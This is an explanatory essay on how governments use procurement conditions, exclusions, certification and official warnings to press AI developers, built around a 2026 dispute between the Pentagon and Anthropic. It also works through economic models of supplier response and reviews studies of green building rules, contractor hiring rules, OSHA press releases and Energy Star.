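# Government procurement and official disfavor as levers on AI developers

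## How governments press AI developers without a ban

Government procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies, now includes AI models. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A government can refuse to buy a product, write terms into its contracts, withhold a security approval or advise the public against the product, all without passing a law to ban it.

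If its product stays legal, a developer that loses government business or approval may or may not change how it makes that product. It might retrain the model, build a separate version for officials, reword a policy, or carry on and sell to everyone else.

Officials can use procurement and official disfavor to ask AI developers for more safeguards or for fewer. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered that all its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the model. In effect, he told developers to drop their own restrictions. That same year, another part of the government was drafting a clause requiring suppliers to protect federal data. Both cases are evidence of how developers respond to a large customer.

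### Four instruments

A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. Hegseth's order is one, and so is the data clause written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's common purchasing. GSA issued the clause at the start of October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

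A procurement exclusion bars a government body, and sometimes its contractors, from buying from a named supplier, but private sales stay lawful. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

Certification is a finding, by a government or an approved assessor, that a product meets a published standard. Authorization, which is narrower, is a government's formal permission for its own agencies to run a particular system. On February 28, 2026, a day after the president's order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. A refused authorization can therefore simply be an indirect form of exclusion.

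An official warning is a public statement by a government body advising against a product that remains legal to sell and use. In March 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software, which stayed on sale.

A ban makes a product unlawful to sell or use, a license requirement makes sales conditional on official permission, a fine punishes a breach of law, and an export control limits who abroad may receive a technology. A developer can avoid a procurement condition by not bidding, but these measures apply even if it gives up government business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and private customers also lost access until the models returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing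 System*, October 2026).

An exclusion comes closer to a ban when it also binds the government's suppliers. About an hour after the president's post, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On that wording, a company that made boots for the army could not have used Claude for payroll. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and offer Claude on their cloud platforms, so the measure could have cut Anthropic off from a large part of its private market.

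The statute that Hegseth relied on is much narrower. It lets the government designate a supplier a supply chain risk if its products could endanger government systems, and exclude that supplier only from contracts involving sensitive national security systems. The formal letter that followed in March stayed closer to the statute. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), read the letter as covering customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. In August the district court ruled largely for the company and called the government's actions "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power", which is probably the best short statement of how punishing a supplier differs from choosing what to buy. A divided federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear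 the case, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### How a US agency comes to buy a model

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues binding purchasing guidance to agencies, and its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 covers buying AI. An agency then needs a contract vehicle, a standing agreement that many agencies can order from without negotiating new terms. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced one with Anthropic in August 2025 under its OneGov program, and made it available to other agencies and to members of Congress and the judiciary.

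Agencies usually add standard conditions at this stage. In its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA told contracting officers to insert the text in all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. Strong objections from industry led GSA to revise the clause twice before it bound any supplier. The June version was substantially different and covered safeguarding data in language models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA then made some further changes that industry groups had asked for, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

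The agency also needs a security authorization. For cloud services, this usually comes through FedRAMP, the federal program for vetting cloud security, and Claude received one in June 2025 for sensitive but unclassified work. Classified work requires further vetting. According to the district court, a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

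Agencies often get AI models through another company rather than directly from the developer. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once Anthropic has supplied the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. This arrangement affects the government's leverage because the firm that signs the contract may not have trained the model. GSA's March draft defined "contractor" as the firm with the direct contract. Where that firm is a cloud reseller, the government's demands reach the developer only through a flow-down (a term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors) or through terms the reseller can negotiate.

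Removal can be much faster than approval. On the day of the president's order, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform it provides to other agencies. The Pentagon gave its own components 180 days to remove them.

In the European Union, member states do most public buying, under common procurement directives. The AI Act regulates private sales as well, so European officials can require by law some of what the US government seeks by contract. British departments buy largely through central framework agreements under the Procurement Act 2023. These agreements serve much the same purpose as GSA's contract vehicles.

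### A ladder of outcomes

Developers can respond to this pressure more or less deeply. The possible responses form a ladder:

1. No change, or withdrawal from the market. The developer leaves its product alone and either puts up with the pressure or stops selling to government. The two belong together because private customers see the same product in both cases.
2. New paperwork or contract terms. The developer signs a statement, documents a practice, or rewrites its usage policy, the contractual terms in which it says what its models may not be used for.
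3. A government edition, meaning a separate version of the product for public customers only.
4. A change to the product everyone gets. When a developer makes such a change to satisfy government, the effect on private customers is a spillover.
5. A change in research or training priorities: what the developer studies, and which abilities it tries to give its models or keep out of them.

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was already looser than its commercial policy. The partners' policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The commercial Claude also has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which cannot intervene and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read.

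A 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows why the distinction between the third and fourth outcomes matters. Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from CDC staff, so Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The district court describes a fix for the CDC and mentions no change for other customers. A special arrangement like this can reduce the pressure on a developer to change its general product.

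The ladder measures the depth of a change, not its merit, since a developer could reach the fourth rung by removing a safeguard. The rungs also overlap somewhat, because a government edition may need a good deal of separate training. Evidence is scarcer for the higher rungs because outsiders can compare published usage policies but see little of a company's research priorities.

### How much government business is worth

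How far up the ladder a developer goes ought to depend in part on how much revenue it stands to lose, but good figures are scarce. Anthropic's are the best, because it filed to sell shares in October 2026. The investor-research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 in its profile *Anthropic*. No single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of the 2026 figure. Sacra breaks the revenue down by customer size and billing type but doesn't give the government's share. The 10 percent figure doesn't help much either, because an agency's purchases of Claude through a cloud company may be counted in that company's total.

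In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly, it would pay $100 million a year, or about 2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The same rate of spending would be only about 0.2 percent of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, because private sales grew quickly while the contract's value stayed fixed. These figures leave out purchases of Claude by other agencies.

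Anthropic's potential indirect losses look far larger. The company told the district court that if all the measures against it stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. A company suing over its losses has reason to estimate them high, but even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. If the estimate is even close to right, the government's leverage over Anthropic came mainly from its influence over other companies' purchases and only slightly from its own purchases.

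Less information is available about the other leading developers. OpenAI is privately held and publishes no such breakdown, and Alphabet, Google's parent, reports its cloud business as a single segment.

### Why cause is hard to show

If a developer changes its model some months after officials complain about it, the complaint may have had little to do with the change. Developers also face demands from customers, new models from rivals, lawsuits, and proposed rules from legislators that a prudent company might adopt early.

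Anthropic's sales rose after the president ordered its exclusion at the end of February 2026, but the totals don't show whether they would have risen faster without the dispute. In early April the company said that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of business customers spending at least $1 million a year had doubled since the end of February, to more than 1,000, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026). However, more than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the government's actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The court suspended the measures on March 26.

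Different kinds of government pressure also arrived close together. After the export-control order in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. If OpenAI had held back a model that summer, an observer could have attributed the delay to the export order, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, or an undisclosed technical problem.

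Official disfavor can also work through private customers, which makes it even harder to trace. Anthropic told investors that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reports. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its stance on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". If a bank reads about the dispute and asks for a new contract term as a result, the government has influenced that contract even though it never requested the change.

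A developer's own aims may also explain its choices. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Such a company might keep a safeguard that costs it sales, or add one that an agency happens to want, for reasons that predate the agency's interest. A record made up of public disputes also tends to overstate how much developers resist, because it leaves out companies that agree at the first request. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

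The most useful evidence therefore comes from comparing a company's government and private products, or firms that sell to government and firms that don't, before and after a rule takes effect. If only the government product changes, and it changes the week the rule takes effect, the rule is fairly clearly the cause. If the model changes for everyone six months later, after a lawsuit and a rival's release, the cause could be the rule, the lawsuit or the release.

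## What economic and legal theory predicts

A supplier interested only in profit will meet a government's demand if refusing would cost it more than complying. By refusing, it loses the profit on its government sales, along with the profit on any private sales that depended on the government's approval. By complying, it has to pay for the work, and it may lose private customers who dislike the changed product. In symbols, it complies when

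*G* + *P* > *C* + *L*

where *G* is the government profit at stake, *P* is the private profit it would lose without approval, *C* is the direct cost of complying, and *L* is the private profit it would lose because the product changed.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, $200 million of it from government. It keeps 60 cents of each dollar as profit, so refusing a government demand would cost it $120 million a year. It could build a government edition for $50 million a year and leave its main product unchanged. Or it could change the main product, which would cost $20 million a year plus the profit on any private sales it lost.

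Private sales are so large that losing even a small share of them can determine which product the developer changes. Those sales of $9.8 billion bring in $5.88 billion of profit, so losing 0.5 percent of them would cost about $29 million. With the $20 million for the work, changing the main product would then cost about as much as building the government edition. The developer therefore changes the main product only if that would lose it less than about 0.5 percent of private sales. If the loss would be larger, it builds the government edition, and private customers see no difference. If a separate edition were impossible, the developer would accept losing about 1.7 percent of private sales before it gave up the government's business.

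The 0.5 percent figure shrinks as private sales grow, and would fall to about 0.26 percent if they doubled and nothing else changed. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026 has less reason each quarter to change its main product for a government customer of fixed size.

The usual argument for spillover is that one product is simpler than two. Ben Dor and Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), suggest that large contractors may find it more efficient to follow the same practices for all their clients. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) similarly claims that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules outside the military. In the example, requirements spill over only when private customers hardly mind the change. They might not mind better record-keeping, but they probably would mind a change in which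 requests the model refuses, whether officials wanted more refusals or fewer. In that case the developer would do better to offer a separate government edition, as many cloud companies have done for FedRAMP.

Signing a statement that promises more than the developer does may cost even less, if officials accept the statement and rarely check it. Suppose the statement costs $1 million, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that the government finds out and cancels its business with the developer. The expected cost is then $13 million, which is less than either honest option.

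The rule considers only profit and leaves out a company's other goals. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then told a court that the resulting measures could cost it billions. The rule could explain that refusal only if Anthropic had expected to lose even more by agreeing, or had not foreseen how severe the government's response would be.

### When private buyers follow the government

Suppose that 2 percent of the developer's private sales depend on government approval. Those sales bring in about $118 million of profit, so refusing now costs about $238 million. The developer's best response depends on what the private buyers want. If they only want the company to have an approved product, the government edition will satisfy them and the 0.5 percent threshold doesn't change. If they insist on buying the approved product itself, an edition reserved for officials won't keep them as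 customers.

| | Private buyers ignore approval | 2% of private sales require the approved product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | $120 million | $238 million |
| Cost of a government edition | $50 million | $168 million |
| Cost of changing the main product | $20 million plus profit on lost private sales | $20 million plus profit on lost private sales |
| Private sales it would risk to change the main product | up to about 0.5% | up to about 2.5% |

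For each additional percentage point of private sales that requires the approved product, the developer will risk a loss one point larger. Such requirements are by far the strongest way for government pressure to change the product everyone gets.

If an exclusion also bound government contractors, as Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic would have done, the developer would risk losing other customers too, and refusing would cost it far more. On this model, the harsher threat makes the developer more likely to comply but doesn't necessarily lead to a deeper change, because the developer would still choose a separate edition if that satisfied officials.

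Why might a private company care what the government approves? Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about AI's risks puts business customers off, and that insurers, auditors, investors and large buyers can therefore reward safer developers. They value an AI investment as

*E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

where *E*(*X*) is the return the buyer expects, *σ*(*X*) is the spread of possible returns, and *λ* measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Say a bank expects $10 million from a model, with a spread of $4 million and a *λ* of 1.5. The model is worth $4 million to it. If a government assessment convinces the bank that the spread is only $2 million, the value rises to $7 million, and the bank should be willing to pay up to $3 million more for the assessed model.

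The paper acknowledges that *E*(*X*) includes the buyer's own returns but leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. A bank gains directly from a model that is hard to hack, so it may well copy a government's security standard, but it gains much less from a model that won't help a stranger make a weapon. Requirements that protect the customer should therefore spread to private sales more readily than requirements that protect everyone else, which would make procurement less useful for reducing AI's wider dangers.

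Tomei and colleagues want standardised disclosures to support all four mechanisms, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. Their case for procurement relies on the US military budget, which they put at $916 billion, and on the Apollo program, whose strict requirements pushed contractors toward technologies that civilian industry later adopted. The total budget is a poor guide to the government's leverage over an AI developer, which cares about the small part it might win. The Apollo comparison is limited because its contractors had practically no other customer for spacecraft.

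### What a missing certificate tells buyers

Private buyers may also treat the lack of a certificate as a warning. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the underlying argument in 1981, and economists call the result "unravelling". Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its own score and can prove it for free. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume a score of 50, so sellers above 50 would do better to prove theirs. Buyers would then assume that the remaining sellers averaged 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to prove their scores too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers can safely assume that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

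*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed the evidence and concluded that unravelling often fails to occur. The simplest reason is cost. In the model in *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014), a seller pays a fixed cost to apply for a certificate. If that cost equals 10 points of quality, a seller scoring 20 is left with 10 after paying. If it stayed out, buyers would group it with the sellers below 20 and assume the group's average quality of 10, so it gains nothing by applying. Every seller below 20 stays out. Buyers still infer lower quality from a missing certificate, but less strongly than if applying were free. At a cost of 50 points, nobody applies, and buyers learn nothing from a missing certificate.

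Buyers also have to know that the seller could have applied. A young company still waiting for an assessor looks like one that fears the result. If certifiers conceal failures, buyers also can't tell a company that failed from one that never applied. Certifiers might do this because sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection and because secrecy can increase a certifier's market power (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole 2013, *Fear of Rejection*). Concealment matters most when sellers are unsure of their own quality, since a seller certain to fail wouldn't pay to apply. AI developers probably are unsure, at least when someone else designs the tests.

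The argument also assumes that buyers agree on what counts as better. That assumption fails when a developer loses approval for keeping a safeguard that some customers like. Tillipman (2026) reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a user boycott after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon helped push Claude to first place in the App Store, just after the government had excluded Anthropic. Official disfavor may even make a developer more attractive to customers like these, in which case *P* in the decision rule is negative.

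### Pass marks and friendly certifiers

Buyers usually learn from official approval that a product passed, but not by how much. The economists Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that certifiers withhold the exact scores they have measured because a mediocre seller will pay for a label that hides its mediocrity, but not for one that reveals it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 50, buyers credit every certified product with 75 and every other product with 25. When applying costs more than about 31 points, this pass-fail label leaves buyers better informed than exact scores would, because so few sellers would apply for exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found exact or fine grades on only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, but on all five of the mandatory labels they examined.

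Their model takes each product's quality as fixed. If sellers can change it, the jump from 25 to 75 gives the maker of a product at 45 a strong reason to improve it by five points. A product at 90 gets the same label as one at 50, so its maker may let quality fall if that saves money. Products should then cluster just above 50, as researchers have found with Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances. Once buyers notice, they will value a labeled product at closer to 50 than to 75.

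For AI, a pass mark could raise weak products to the standard without encouraging research beyond it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe a remedy they call an "honors" scheme, in which the certifier gives most successful applicants a pass and publishes exact scores only for the best. This would give developers near the top a reason to do further work.

When several certifiers compete, a seller can also choose among them. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, model this as a game in three stages. The seller picks a certifier, the certifier endorses the product or declines (and may demand changes first), and buyers then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more buyers.

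Lerner and Tirole find that sellers of more attractive products use more lenient certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. Suppose buyers adopt a product once they expect a quality of 60. If they already expect 55, approval from a certifier that passes 80 percent of such products can be enough to persuade them. If they expect 40, that certifier's approval is not enough, because it could raise their expectation only to 50 even if every product it rejected were worth zero. The seller of the weaker product therefore needs a stricter certifier and has to accept a greater risk of rejection.

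Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found the same pattern among bodies that set technical standards. Higher-quality standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to sponsors, and those bodies asked sponsors for fewer concessions.

Government purchasing rules can upset this balance. A lenient certifier's approval is worth less only if buyers know which certifiers are lenient and trust them less. If an agency accepts certificates from any certifier on an approved list, they all qualify the seller equally, so the seller loses nothing by choosing the most lenient certifier. The agency can prevent this by assigning the certifier itself or by checking certifiers' work, but both require staff with technical skill.

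### Whether public purchases displace private ones

Even when a government gets the product it asked for, private buyers may respond in ways that offset the effect. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, analysed governments that pay extra for environmentally better goods. If each additional unit costs more to make than the last, public purchases raise the price and private buyers switch to other goods. A city that orders 100 more tons of recycled paper might lead private firms to buy 60 tons less, so total use rises by only 40 tons. With large economies of scale, the city's order can instead lower the cost per ton and lead private firms to buy more too.

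Software is close to the second case. A developer pays once to make a model more secure and can then sell the improvement to a million customers, so an agency's purchase need not reduce the supply for anyone else. It may help pay for improvements that private customers also receive, but only if they use the same product as the agency. A separate government edition splits the market and loses some of the economies of scale.

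However, each answer from an AI model uses computing chips, and when chips are scarce a big government order can crowd out private use, as Marron describes. A company's best security engineers are also limited in number, and if they spend a year on a government edition they aren't improving the main one. If the government excludes a developer that has more demand than capacity, the developer can sell the freed capacity to private customers, so losing the contract hurts it less than the contract's value suggests.

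### The legal argument over regulating by contract

Legal scholars call it "regulation by contract" when governments use purchase terms to set rules that no legislature has passed. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) laid much of the groundwork by showing that agencies make policy when they buy software, even unintentionally. For example, Wisconsin's courts used a commercial program called COMPAS to help assess offenders at sentencing. When a defendant challenged it, the courts could not establish how the program took gender into account, and the state had apparently left that choice to the vendor.

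Mulligan and Bamberger criticize procurement as agencies practise it, though people sometimes cite their article in favor of regulating by contract. Purchasing law focuses on price and fair competition between bidders. When agencies buy a system, they are mostly free of the duties to consult the public and explain their reasoning that apply when they write a rule. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to meet those duties before adopting a system, with help from central teams of technical experts.

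Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, argue for using procurement to govern AI because an agency can put terms into its next contract without waiting for legislation, fit them to the use at hand, and revise them as the technology changes. Their best example is the Houston school district, which used a private firm's algorithm when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The firm claimed its method as a trade secret, so the district couldn't defend its decisions in court. A clause requiring the firm to disclose the algorithm's purpose and how well it worked would have solved much of the problem.

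Ben Dor and Coglianese also expect vendors to extend such practices to other clients. But they focus mainly on custom tools built for agencies, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model already has a large private market to protect. They add that better purchasing would be worthwhile even if it reformed only the public sector, which is a fair reply to anyone who judges it only by its effects outside government.

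The main opponent is Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor at the University of Bristol, whose *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls Britain's reliance on this approach a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible but wrong answer. Orla Lynskey's 2024 review in Jotwell identifies two assumptions he rejects. One is that a purchasing office can discipline both the supplier and the department that wants the system. Purchasing offices normally work for such departments, and a welfare office that wants a system quickly may share more interests with its supplier than with the purchasing official trying to slow them down.

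The other assumption is that the government writes the rules and the supplier follows them, but official principles such as "fairness" are too vague to put in a contract, so buyers borrow industry standards or let the supplier decide what the words require. Sanchez-Graells adds that the supplier often controls the self-assessment as well. The $1 million signature in the worked example is this kind of self-assessment.

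Mulligan and Bamberger's expert teams would narrow the skills gap, but they wouldn't change whom a purchasing office works for. Sanchez-Graells instead proposes an independent regulator, which according to Lynskey would act through certification and permission to deploy. Sanchez-Graells therefore accepts withholding approval in principle, but objects to leaving each buyer to invent the rules and enforce them against its own colleagues.

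Some evidence from actual contracts supports him. Researchers writing for the Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Standard boilerplate made up 77 percent, transparency terms 5.3 percent, and fairness and accountability terms about 2.4 percent. These percentages don't measure how demanding the contracts were, because a single strict clause can matter more than fifty routine ones. But they suggest that few buyers were using the freedom Coglianese and Lampmann describe.

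Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, raises a different objection. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and officials negotiate them without the public debate that a statute gets. If the government breaks a term limiting how it may use a model, the developer usually has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Tillipman was writing about military AI in 2026, when the Pentagon was using its contracts to remove developers' restrictions. Coglianese and Lampmann had imagined a buyer that wanted more accountability, but the speed and flexibility they praised are equally useful to a buyer that wants less.

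Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, thinks governments should use procurement to influence AI developers while they wait for binding rules. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), she argues that purchasing requirements reach engineers before they settle a system's architecture and training data, when changes are still inexpensive. She would disqualify bids that fail legal requirements and give extra marks for qualities such as traceability. She expects that if several large states adopted similar criteria, manufacturers would apply them to everything they sell, much as companies often follow European Union rules worldwide.

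That is plausible for arms makers, which sell mostly to governments, but the hypothetical AI developer would respond differently. Suppose five governments each spent $200 million a year with it. If they agreed on one set of criteria, a single $50 million edition could serve them all, and the developer would have no more reason than before to change its main product. If each government required its own edition, the five would cost $250 million. If one $20 million change to the main product could satisfy all five governments, the developer would make that change instead, even at the risk of losing nearly 4 percent of its private sales.

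## Statistical studies of purchasing rules, labels and publicity

The best evidence on how firms respond to this kind of pressure comes from industries far from AI. Economists have studied green rules for public buildings, hiring rules for federal contractors, and press releases about dangerous workplaces. In each case the government pressured some cities or firms and left many similar ones alone. The behavior of those left alone gives some idea of what the others would have done without the pressure.

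### Whether private builders copied city governments

In the 2000s, some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design). LEED is run by the U.S. Green Building Council, a nonprofit, and gives buildings points for features ranging from bicycle racks to the cleanup of a polluted site. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private developers, who were not bound by the city rules, followed them anyway.

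Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded than other cities, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched the adopting cities with others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars. They excluded seven cities that also imposed green requirements on private builders, and the four largest cities, which had no plausible match. This left 26 adopting cities and 180 comparison cities, with data from 2001 to 2008.

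A city rule added about 2.1 private LEED registrations a year, relative to the comparison cities. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30 percent increase, because the average city in the matched sample had 7.4 private registrations over the whole period. The rule added only about 0.56 government registrations a year, so private developers registered almost four extra buildings for every extra public one.

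Simcoe and Toffel think developers copied the cities because the rules gave architects a reason to learn the LEED standard. Until then, in their view, developers had been waiting for architects who knew the standard, and architects had been waiting for developers who wanted it. After the rules, about nine more architects, engineers and contractors a year passed the LEED exam in each adopting city, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The rules did not have more effect where residents already cared about the environment, as they should have if they worked by making people aware of LEED. Nor did they have more effect in small cities, where few suppliers compete, as they should have if they worked by making suppliers cheaper.

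They tested this explanation in cities that had no rule of their own, by counting the adopting cities 25 to 50 miles away. A rule that far away should hardly influence a local developer directly, but architects who learned LEED because of it also take jobs in nearby cities. Cities with more of these distant rules around them had more accredited professionals and, through them, more private LEED projects.

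The before-and-after evidence is weaker. Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities over time and found that private registrations grew faster in adopting cities after the rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It was significant for cities that bordered an adopter, where the sample was larger. A registration also records only an intention to build green, and the study didn't measure energy use.

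Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where governments buy little or where private buyers gain nothing directly. Public bodies account for about 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, while the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth about 2 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. LEED certification also partly paid for itself. The extra design work and documentation cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project, and other studies found that rents were 3 to 5 percent higher in certified buildings.

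### Whether a change outlasts the contract

Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, found that federal contractors kept changing after their contracts had ended. A supplier interested only in profit should instead drop a costly change once the government stops paying for it.

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson issued in 1965 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required contractors to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan for every workplace they ran, including those that did no government work. A contractor therefore couldn't comply by setting up a separate site for its federal business, as an AI developer might comply with a purchasing rule by making a separate edition of its model for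 the government.

Miller used the racial breakdowns that larger employers filed each year from 1978 to 2004 to compare about 36,000 workplaces that became contractors during the period and later stopped with about 162,000 that never held a contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. Over the next five years, it rose 0.8 percentage points more at the contractors than in the comparison group, from a starting point of about 14 percent. In the five years after a workplace stopped being a contractor, the share rose by another 0.8 points. Only about 35 percent of the workplaces were still contractors a year after first becoming contractors.

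Miller suggests that employers kept going because, as contractors, they had invested in better ways of choosing staff, such as job tests, trained personnel officers and links with schools and employment agencies. Having already paid for these, they had little reason to drop them. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and Miller can't rule out others, such as employers revising their beliefs about Black applicants. Hope of another contract seems less likely to be the reason, because employers that later won one showed no more persistence than those that didn't, and a workplace's racial makeup hadn't predicted whether it would become a contractor.

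Contractors were unlikely to be audited or barred under the rule. In 2004 officials reviewed about 1 percent of the workplaces it covered. By 2001 the government had barred only 43 of more than 500,000 contractors, and it later reinstated about 60 percent of those 43. Enforcement still seems to have mattered somewhat, because the effect was substantially larger at firms with several sites, which officials were more likely to audit.

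The result may not hold for later years of the same program. The Census Bureau working paper *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* applied a method based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Its data came from different records, which might account for part of the disagreement. Most large employers may also have adopted the same hiring methods by 2000, so that becoming a contractor no longer changed much.

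### Whether publicity about one firm moves others

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fines American workplaces that break safety rules, but in a typical year it and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of all workplaces. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release about any inspection that led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade journals. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff publicly, so firms couldn't aim for a penalty just below it.

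Johnson (2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. A poultry plant fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. If other workplaces near the first plant later became safer than those near the second, the publicity probably caused the difference.

Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the following three years at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers. Across 9,761 inspections, workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations each, compared with an average of 2.3. Regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, a reduction of about 1.7 violations, or 73 percent. Johnson estimated that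 OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

The 73 percent figure is imprecise. The standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is impossible because it exceeds the average number of violations. The effect also weakened with distance. Across all workplaces within 50 kilometers, it was about 0.7 fewer violations, or 30 percent, still large for something as cheap as a press release.

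Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their own workers would react. In areas with strong unions, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at similar workplaces within 10 kilometers, but Johnson found no effect in areas with weak unions. Employers also corrected about as many violations of types the publicized firm hadn't committed as of types it had, so they weren't simply learning what inspectors were looking for.

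An official warning against a lawful product would probably have less effect than OSHA's publicity, because OSHA was publicizing violations of the law and could inspect and fine other workplaces next. The result on unions also suggests that publicity works only when someone who hears it can penalize the company. A large customer can switch to another AI developer, and a sought-after engineer can resign, but a person harmed by someone else's use of a model has no similar way to penalize the company that made it.

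### Energy Star and the federal computer order

Energy Star combined a label with a requirement that federal agencies buy labeled products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the voluntary label in 1992 for computers and monitors, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Energy Star Program* (2010). To earn the label, a computer had to switch automatically to a low-power state of 30 watts or less when not in use.

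In April 1993 President Clinton gave agencies 180 days to start buying only computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star standard, with exceptions for cost, availability and performance. In his order, he described the federal government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment and required suppliers to deliver machines with the power-saving feature turned on.

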